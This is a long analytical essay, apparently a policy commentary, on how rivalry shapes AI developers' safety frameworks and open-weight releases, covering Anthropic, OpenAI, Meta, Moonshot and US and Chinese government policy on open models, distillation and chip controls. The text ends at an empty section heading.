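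The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers use other models as a reference in a much safer way. It reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must itself have acceptable risks, so a careless release can't serve as the standard. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make a proper comparison, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model.

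OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The document says OpenAI reviews the safety reports on its most capable models every six months, but doesn't consider an update necessary if a model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. This saves OpenAI some paperwork without allowing it to accept more risk. The document has no clause like section 4.3, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. That commitment could still limit risk if OpenAI relaxed its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable here too.

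### Was Anthropic right to change its policy?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it, but they still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have attracted public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention, whereas a report that admits to high risk and defends the release will attract much less of both. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because Anthropic would have sacrificed something by pausing.

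Williams and Freund support the change mainly because they think it is more honest. They didn't expect Anthropic to pause even under the old policy, and the footnote already gave it a way to avoid pausing. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that each release added little risk, even when that was false. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund therefore prefer an open change of policy, with regular risk reports and published safety goals, to a promise they expect to be broken.

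That argument is persuasive about the old promise, but the new policy still leaves Anthropic tempted to play down marginal risk. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that the marginal risk is low, and it writes the report that makes the case. The policy requires outside review only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the report's public version, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Williams and Freund say that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework", and that it could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

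The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company, because competitors would probably continue and some might be less careful. The argument is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, because a leading developer is unlikely to lose its place in the industry in that time. Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to short pauses and made only the longer ones conditional.

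The argument also depends on Anthropic being more responsible than the companies that would overtake it. Perhaps it is, but a competitor could believe the same about itself. If every developer continues because it distrusts the others, they create the race that each says it wants to avoid.

Anthropic also had more influence over its competitors than the argument suggests. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and Europe. They worry that other developers will now use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports. They also think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, because it says that no company can solve the problem alone.

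### Has a developer used one of these clauses?

No developer appears to have openly lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. For OpenAI, the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't done so under section 4.3, which requires a public statement. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, its first model at the Critical level, it relied on the model's own safeguards and didn't cite a competitor. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence about section 4.2, because the Safety Advisory Group could take competitors' models into account without announcing it.

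Anthropic seems never to have used its 2024 footnote either. It instead rewrote the policy because of what competitors might do, not because of a particular release. This is the clearest case so far of competition lowering a developer's written standards, and it happened before the danger Anthropic described had appeared. A company that can revise its own policy has little need for an escape clause. Anthropic (2026) called its policy voluntary when it announced the new version, and OpenAI can revise its framework too.

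OpenAI may be about to do that. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a rewrite, a stronger term than OpenAI used. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face, Astra's cyber capabilities and rapid progress in its own research as reasons for the change. It did not mention competitors or say whether section 4.3 would remain.

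## Why do companies open or close their model weights when a rival moves?

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, though it can restore a safeguard it has relaxed. Companies still publish weights, including those of expensive models. Sam Altman described the models OpenAI gave away in August 2025 as the result of billions of dollars of research (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The reason is usually commercial, and it depends on how much the company could have earned by keeping the model to itself.

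### What a company gives up by publishing

When a company publishes its model's weights, outside developers build on the model, and some become customers for the company's other products. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud computing also benefits when AI models become cheap, because it uses them or rents out the computers that run them. Cheap models also hurt competitors that make their money selling access to models. Publishing makes financial sense if these benefits are worth more than the sales the company loses because customers can now run the model themselves or rent it from a cheaper host.

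In a made-up example, a leading company earns 100 a year from its best model. If it published the weights, it would lose 60 of that and gain 15, so it keeps the model closed. A company well behind earns 10 a year from its best model and would lose 6 by publishing. If it would also gain 15, it publishes.

A rival's release can make publishing worthwhile by reducing L, the sales a company would lose by publishing. Suppose the leading company also sells an older model for 20 a year. Publishing its weights would cost 12 in sales and bring a gain of 10, so the company keeps them closed. Then a rival publishes a free model of about the same quality, and sales of the older model fall to 5. The company now has at most 5 to lose, so publishing pays if the gain is still above 5. The gain may have fallen too, because developers who already have the rival's model have less use for another one.

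If this account is right, an open release should lead competitors to publish models of roughly the same quality and keep clearly better ones closed. Companies with few sales to protect should be the ones that publish their best models.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek let people use the weights for almost anything. On 31 January, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a Reddit Q&A that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). But in the full reply, which Willison (2025) quotes, Altman said that this was his personal view, that some colleagues didn't share it, and that a new open-source strategy was "not our current highest priority".

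Releasing an open model had become a higher priority for OpenAI by 31 March, when Altman promised one within several months. OpenAI then postponed it twice. Altman attributed the first delay to an unexpected and "quite amazing" development (Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July, a week before the new date, he postponed the launch again for more safety tests, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 127 days after the promise.

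There is strong evidence that Chinese competition influenced OpenAI's decision to release open models, because Altman, who made the decision, said so. In mid-August he told reporters that without an OpenAI release, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. NDTV quotes his remarks to CNBC about this factor: "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large." The explanation also suited OpenAI's marketing. In Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025), Altman presents the release as an open AI system created in the United States and "based on democratic values".

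R1's contribution is harder to judge. NDTV mentions DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as influences, but Moonshot released K2 in July, more than three months after OpenAI's promise. K2 may have made OpenAI keener to follow through, but it can't have caused the original decision. OpenAI had also used Chinese competition as an argument for staying closed. Goldman (2025) recalls in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that the company had said Chinese firms would use an open model to improve their own.

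Customer demand gave OpenAI another reason to release an open model. Some banks don't want their data to leave their own computers, and a factory may need a model that works without the internet. OpenAI couldn't serve either with a model that ran only in the cloud. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told Goldman that OpenAI wanted to be part of this market, and doubted that the decision was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI told journalists that most of its API customers were already using other companies' open models as well. OpenAI had therefore already lost some of the sales that its own open model might have taken away.

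OpenAI was careful about what it gave away. By its own tests, gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini, one of its paid reasoning models. Two days later, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept it closed. Rao had predicted in April that the open model would be big but not too big, since OpenAI couldn't risk competing with itself. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had used only publicly known components, so competitors could learn little from the design. Interconnected notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b as the best American open model, but behind R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. All this fits the prediction that a rival's open release leads other companies to release open models of similar quality.

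Interconnected argues that R1 shaped how OpenAI published gpt-oss. Both models have permissive licences and show their full reasoning, which OpenAI had previously hidden from users because competitors could train on it. These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because both could have other explanations. VentureBeat reports that a permissive licence was the most common request from developers, and a company can hardly hide the reasoning of a model that runs on other people's computers.

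Rivals influenced OpenAI's decision to open a model, but competition doesn't seem to have weakened the safety tests, which helped determine when the model was released. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous by training it on sensitive biology and cybersecurity material and removing its tendency to refuse. Insiders had complained that spring that OpenAI ran this kind of test only on older models. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and three outside groups of experts reviewed that conclusion. OpenAI also compared the model with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's to assess marginal risk, but the High threshold didn't depend on what those companies had published.

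### Meta's changes of direction

Meta published its Llama models from 2023 and became the best-known Western supporter of open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the commercial case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had little to lose by giving Llama away, because it didn't make its living by selling access to models, and Zuckerberg expected competition to be so intense that publishing any one model would not give away a large advantage. Meta also had much to gain, because it didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

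A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, because very capable systems would raise new safety concerns. On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and offered outside companies only a private preview. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even less accessible than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

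Meta closed Muse Spark's weights while the model was still behind its leading rivals. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57 for the leading OpenAI and Google models, according to *The Open Secret*, a commentary. *The Open Secret* argues that Meta had used openness to catch up and dropped it once its investment had to earn a return. The Next Web (2026) points to the model's design, since a company that publishes gives up the advantage of keeping its innovations private while rivals are trying to close a gap in capability. The two explanations are compatible, because both treat openness as help to competitors that Meta had become less willing to give.

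A change in what Meta sells explains the decision better than its position in the race does. Meta now offers a programming interface for outside developers, and a free download competes directly with it. Meta has also spent far more. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint podcast, 2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the models. The 2024 letter was based on the assumption that Meta had little to lose by publishing, which was much less true by 2026. This explanation is an inference from Meta's business, because nobody has published minutes or messages from the decision.

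Meta went back to open weights within months. In August 2026 it published Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark, under a permissive licence. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it still planned to open version 1.2 but hadn't decided whether to open 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. It released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks this model is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point.

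A few days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a closed model. Lambert ranks it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons (Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent remark that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

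The licence also protects Meta's business. Meta describes the commercial terms as "limited", and Lambert lists the main conditions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company with revenue of more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement.
- Users must follow Meta's rules on acceptable use.
- The same conditions cover modified versions of the model and the text it produces.

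A retailer with sales of $250 million a year would need Meta's permission to build Muse Spark Open into a product, however little that product earned. Companies can still use the model internally. Llama's licence required a separate agreement only from services with more than 700 million monthly users, which exempted almost everyone. Lambert expects many companies to ignore Muse Spark Open's conditions and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

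Rivals probably influenced Meta's return to open weights, but the evidence is only moderate. Wang said that open-source AI would come to dominate and that its centre of gravity should stay in the United States, which suggests that China's lead in open models mattered. The October releases by other Western companies could have affected the release date, but not the decision, because Wang had already announced in August that Meta planned to open version 1.2.

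### Kimi K3 and the shortage of computers

Moonshot published the weights of its best model, something OpenAI and Meta had avoided. It unveiled the model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026, and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot still promised to release the weights by 27 July. Anyone can now download them.

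Moonshot released K3's weights when it already had more customers than it could serve. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing them lets Moonshot use hardware that other companies have already paid for. Hosting companies can run K3 for customers Moonshot would otherwise turn away, while Moonshot continues to sell subscriptions and access through its own interface. The licence also requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement, which gives Moonshot a way to share in the proceeds.

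Another made-up example shows why the shortage matters. Customers want 300 units of service at a price of 1 each, but the developer can supply only 100. If it keeps the model closed, it earns 100. If it publishes the weights, competition among hosts lowers the price to 0.9. The developer still sells its 100 units and earns 90, while other hosts sell the remaining 200 for 180. If they pay the developer a fifth of that revenue, it gets another 36, for a total of 126.

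If the developer instead has enough computers to serve every customer, it earns 300 by staying closed. If it publishes the weights and loses half its customers to other hosts, it earns 162, with 135 from its own sales and 27 from its share of theirs. Publishing the same model under the same licence is therefore profitable for a developer that is short of computers but costs one with plenty 138. US export controls on advanced chips are one reason Chinese developers are short of computing capacity.

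Moonshot didn't respond to Krywko's questions, so the explanation comes from an outside expert. The rush of subscribers in July can't be the original reason, since Moonshot had published Kimi K2 a year earlier. A lasting shortage is more plausible. K3 is good evidence that a company close to the frontier may publish its best model, but nothing shows that Moonshot did so because of a particular rival's launch.

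### Western companies follow in autumn 2026

*The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by 7 October several Western companies had released open models within a week. The American start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam, and the French company Mistral announced Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Both published their scores before their weights, and Meta released the weights of a stronger model while they were still preparing theirs. Mistral released its weights later in October.

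Amazon joined the companies releasing open models on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese open models. Amazon rents out computers, so it can profit from a free model that customers run on its machines. It is a clearer example than Meta now is of a company that earns its money elsewhere.

Chinese developers were well ahead in the market these companies were entering. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He ranks Muse Spark Open above Zhipu's GLM 5.2 but below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Western companies may not need to match the Chinese leaders, though, because Lambert has repeatedly found that people adopt a Western open model far more than a Chinese one of similar size and quality, even if the Chinese one comes out first. A Western company that is late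 and somewhat behind therefore has more to gain from publishing its model.

| Company | What it opened | What it kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, about as good as o4-mini | GPT-5, launched two days later |
| Meta, October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, probably based on version 1.2 | Muse Wonder, launched a few days before |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Kimi K3, its best model | No stronger model that it had announced |
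| Reflection, October 2026 | Beam, its first model | No stronger model that it had announced |

Like OpenAI, Google releases the weights of less capable models (Gemma) and keeps its stronger ones (Gemini) closed. Competition has therefore led the large American companies to release the weights of more models, but not of their best ones. Wang's mention of security suggests that safety concerns may be part of the reason, but the wish to protect sales would produce the same result. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart as long as the most dangerous model is also the most valuable one.

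### How far behind are open models?

The value of a closed model depends partly on how long customers have to wait for a free one that is just as good. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, estimated this lag in September 2026 using METR's measurements. METR tests models on tasks that take people a known amount of time and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla also cites an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a different measure.

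The lengths that closed models can handle have doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can complete tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can. For open models, the doubling time is 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This is a calculation rather than a forecast, since Mozilla used a simplified version of METR's method and a single strong closed release can widen the gap again.

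Other measures show a smaller gap. On Epoch's capabilities index, closed models have led by an average of 8 points, but on 1 September the lead was 5. That would be a lead of two and a half months if 8 points correspond to four months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much.

The gap between models varies widely by kind of work, which an average doesn't show. Kimi K3 came first in a public ranking of models that build websites. But on a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Businesses that need this kind of work still have a reason to pay for Fable 5.

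The September figures may already be too favourable to open models, because Astra, Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2 all came out later. In mid-October, Lambert noted that Moonshot and Zhipu hadn't released anything comparable since the summer.

### Does openness tighten the race or drain its funding?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main safety argument against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that sharing code and research would keep the leading developers close together. A leader would then be less likely to slow down and add safeguards to a very powerful system, because it would risk being overtaken. He still expected openness to spread the benefits of AI sooner, and thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good.

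The same reasoning appears in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Bostrom co-wrote. In its example of two hostile teams whose capabilities are public, openness that halved the leader's lead would also halve the leader's level of safety.

The competing view is that free models leave developers less money to spend on the race. Suppose a model costs 12 to develop and earns 3 a month until a free equivalent appears, after which it earns nothing. The developer breaks even if the equivalent appears after four months, but loses 3 if it appears after three, and wouldn't start if it expected that. VentureBeat raised a version of this worry when OpenAI published gpt-oss, asking who would pay for AI at all once free models were good enough. Bostrom also recognised that a company has less reason to do research if it can't profit from it.

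The two effects can occur together. In this example, if the free model will arrive on a fixed date, a developer that holds back a finished model for an extra month of safety tests loses 3, a quarter of its income. Thin profits would then discourage new projects and rush existing ones. But if competitors need access to the model before they can copy it, for instance by training on its outputs, a delayed launch also delays the copy, and the developer still gets its four months of sales. The loss from a delay therefore depends on how open developers catch up, which can't be inferred from the measured lag.

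So far there is little sign that open models have slowed investment. OpenAI announced $40 billion in new funding on the day it promised an open model, two months after R1. Its annual revenue rate rose from $10 billion in June 2025 to $13 billion in August, and Meta's enormous spending came later. Prices have fallen. Mozilla found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what it did 45 months earlier, so the price halved roughly every seven and a half months. But customers still pay for models better than the free ones, and Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its predecessor. Investment might have grown faster without open competition, but nobody can observe that.

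Even developers of open models need income. DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for output as before. Mozilla describes this as the first such increase for an open model. If other companies do the same, free weights will put less pressure on closed developers' prices, because most customers must pay somebody to run the model.

Bostrom's argument has some support, but it fits open weights less well than the open research he mainly had in mind. Weights give a competitor a finished model to adapt and sell, but not the data and methods needed to build the next one. The leaders' closest competitors are also other closed developers. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model's hacking skills, a delay of about a fifth of a 4.4-month lead over open models. Anthropic had no such lead to close, because Fable 5 was already on sale.

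## How has rivalry between the United States and China changed openness?

Meta had few model sales to lose by publishing its Llama models in 2024, but officials in Washington worried that a foreign army could download them. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army, had adapted Llama for possible military use. According to Dawn's reprint of the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), six researchers from three institutions started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained it further to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions, and called the result ChatBIT.

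The report showed that people close to the Chinese army were trying to use American open models, but not that they had gained much from them. The researchers had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". They wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but didn't explain how they had measured performance, and Reuters couldn't confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. Two researchers at a state aircraft maker had separately described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Meta's licence prohibited all of these uses, but the company had few ways to enforce it.

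Within days, Meta made Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI system, and Oracle was already using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents. This work almost certainly began before the Reuters story, so the story may have hurried the announcement but probably didn't cause the policy. Gizmodo pointed out that the announcement departed from Meta's own rules on acceptable use. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, cited the change when discussing Western companies that appeared to have ignored their stated ethical principles.

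Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also made an argument that soon became common in Washington. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as much of it had with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States took part. He therefore thought it better for the standard to be American. In 2025 Meta extended its offer of Llama to allied governments (*Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025).

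Keeping models closed did not keep American technology out of China. When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, programmers there switched to open systems, mostly Meta's at the time, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025).

### Four proposals that Washington dropped

The US government considered restricting American open models before it decided to promote them. President Biden ordered a review in October 2023, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department concluded that restrictions weren't needed for the time being, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later President Trump told the government in his AI Action Plan to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI". The commentary *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* (2025) describes this as a key strategy for beating China. DeepSeek's R1 had come out six months before the plan,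 but there is better evidence that the general rivalry with China motivated the policy than that R1 did. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, indicated that the administration also opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

Officials were much less comfortable with Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025:

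- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have cut off American access to them without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an official warning that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
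- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four, according to Axios' sources. To avoid raising tensions with Beijing, the administration also held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, though a committee of several agencies had approved the additions in 2025. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Reuters for this account.

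Kimi K3 brought the idea back in July 2026. By then, some opponents of restrictions had left the White House, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials had become more worried about hacking. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But a strong benchmark score doesn't show that a model is good at hacking. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that American and British government testers found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

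In 2026, American officials discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. These options were harsher than those of the year before. After technology companies protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive instead. Industry officials expected no tough measures before the September visit of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

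In August the White House completed a voluntary arrangement for reviewing advanced models before release, and left open models out of it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly does not restrict open models that are already public. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warned that the omission could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration probably did not intend. The government could add open models later, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. For now, officials want other countries to adopt American open models, as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, explained in Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

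### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

The companies made their case in a public letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the most notable company not to sign.

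The signatories argued that open weights lower prices, encourage competition and protect customers from depending on a single supplier. They accepted that published weights carry risks, partly because modified copies are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders against AI-assisted hackers need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They never mentioned China, although the debate in Washington was about Chinese models. The omission probably made it easier for companies that disagreed about K3 to sign.

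They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a common technique for improving and testing models. They distinguished it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models," which they said warranted targeted legal and commercial measures. That distinction allowed OpenAI to sign, even though days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as warning policymakers about both distillation and powerful open weights.

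Nearly everyone in the argument had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, while companies such as Replit build their products on other developers' models and want them to be cheap. OpenAI might fear letting the government decide which models companies can sell. The letter may still be right, but its 235 signatures are better evidence of how many companies benefit from open models than of whether those models are safe.

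In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that it would make no difference whether such a government published the weights, because the most dangerous model might be one it trained secretly for its army.

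Amodei also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks. He considered open weights potentially riskier here, but thought that a ban on their use by American businesses would do nothing to stop criminals. He proposed three measures instead:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and stop smuggling;
- act against industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

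Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and used biology as his example. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The signatories had argued mostly from cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it. Both could be right about their own examples, which is a good reason to test models separately for each danger, as Amodei suggested.

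Anthropic's denial is harder to reconcile with some of the reporting. The New York Times found that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. One of Axios' sources said that leading laboratories or their allies came to the administration every few months with an idea for banning open-source models, though the source didn't name Anthropic. The accounts may be partly compatible, because limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. Those limits would still weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

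### Distillation, chips and delays

The White House drew almost the same line on distillation as the letter. Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The main signs of the covert kind are fraudulent accounts and tricks for evading access limits. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Kratsios had already promised a crackdown in an April memo. In July he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

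Distillation from Fable probably doesn't explain most of K3's ability. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale less than six weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and the US government forced it off the market for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, but training for a model as large as K3 must have been far along by then. K3 could also have learned from older American models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

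The accusation soon spread to other companies. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

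Distillation is closely connected to chip controls because it saves computing power. In a made-up example, a developer needs 120 units of computing to train a strong model from scratch, but only 40 if it also learns from a rival model's answers.

| Computing available | Training time with distillation | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units a month | 4 months | 12 months |
| 5 units a month | 8 months | 24 months |

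Halving the supply of chips doubles the wait with or without distillation, so distillation saves 16 months instead of 8. Stricter chip controls therefore give a developer more reason to distil. This supports Amodei's view that chip controls and measures against distillation should be combined.

It is hard to tell how much such measures delayed Chinese models in late 2026. The best sign of a delay is the lull that Nathan Lambert noticed in mid-October, when neither Moonshot nor Zhipu (also called Z.ai) had matched the newest American models since the summer. Chinese developers were certainly short of computers, and a shortage that limits the service a company can sell probably slows its training too. But Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so three quiet months could also be a normal gap between generations.

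The newest chip rule came too late to explain the lull. In mid-November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to outside companies' data centres in countries under an arms embargo, and required licences for five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A Chinese developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in another country, so the rule could cause further delays, mostly in 2027.

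U.S. chip controls may have both slowed Chinese AI companies and made them more open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives the chip shortage as one reason Chinese start-ups publish their models, along with the attention that helps them find investors and staff. If he is right, the controls encouraged the release of many free models that some U.S. officials then wanted to ban.

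### Openness and control in Beijing

Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, as Moonshot was launching K3. He called on countries to "encourage open source" but also to keep AI secure and controllable, and said governments must keep improving their measures against a "loss of control".

In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) thinks Xi's remark about open source restates existing policy, since China used a very similar line in 2023. He would have expected stronger support if Beijing were fully committed, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. He also cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, from human control over AI to the state's control over technology. Webster traces the phrase about openness to a 2017 government plan and concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and control.

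China's government had been discussing restrictions before Xi spoke. Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to Quartz (2026), but there was no timetable and no certainty that restrictions would follow. Some later descriptions made the plan sound more definite than it was. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* explains that the only written proposal came from a round table of legal scholars and wasn't official.

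On 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

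The exemption protects K3, which is already public, more clearly than its successors. If a developer needs even a simplified licence to publish a new model's weights, the government can refuse it. A developer that sells access through an interface would not need that licence, so the rules could make closed models slightly more attractive even if officials approve every application. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke sees the draft rules as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

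### Where one government followed the other

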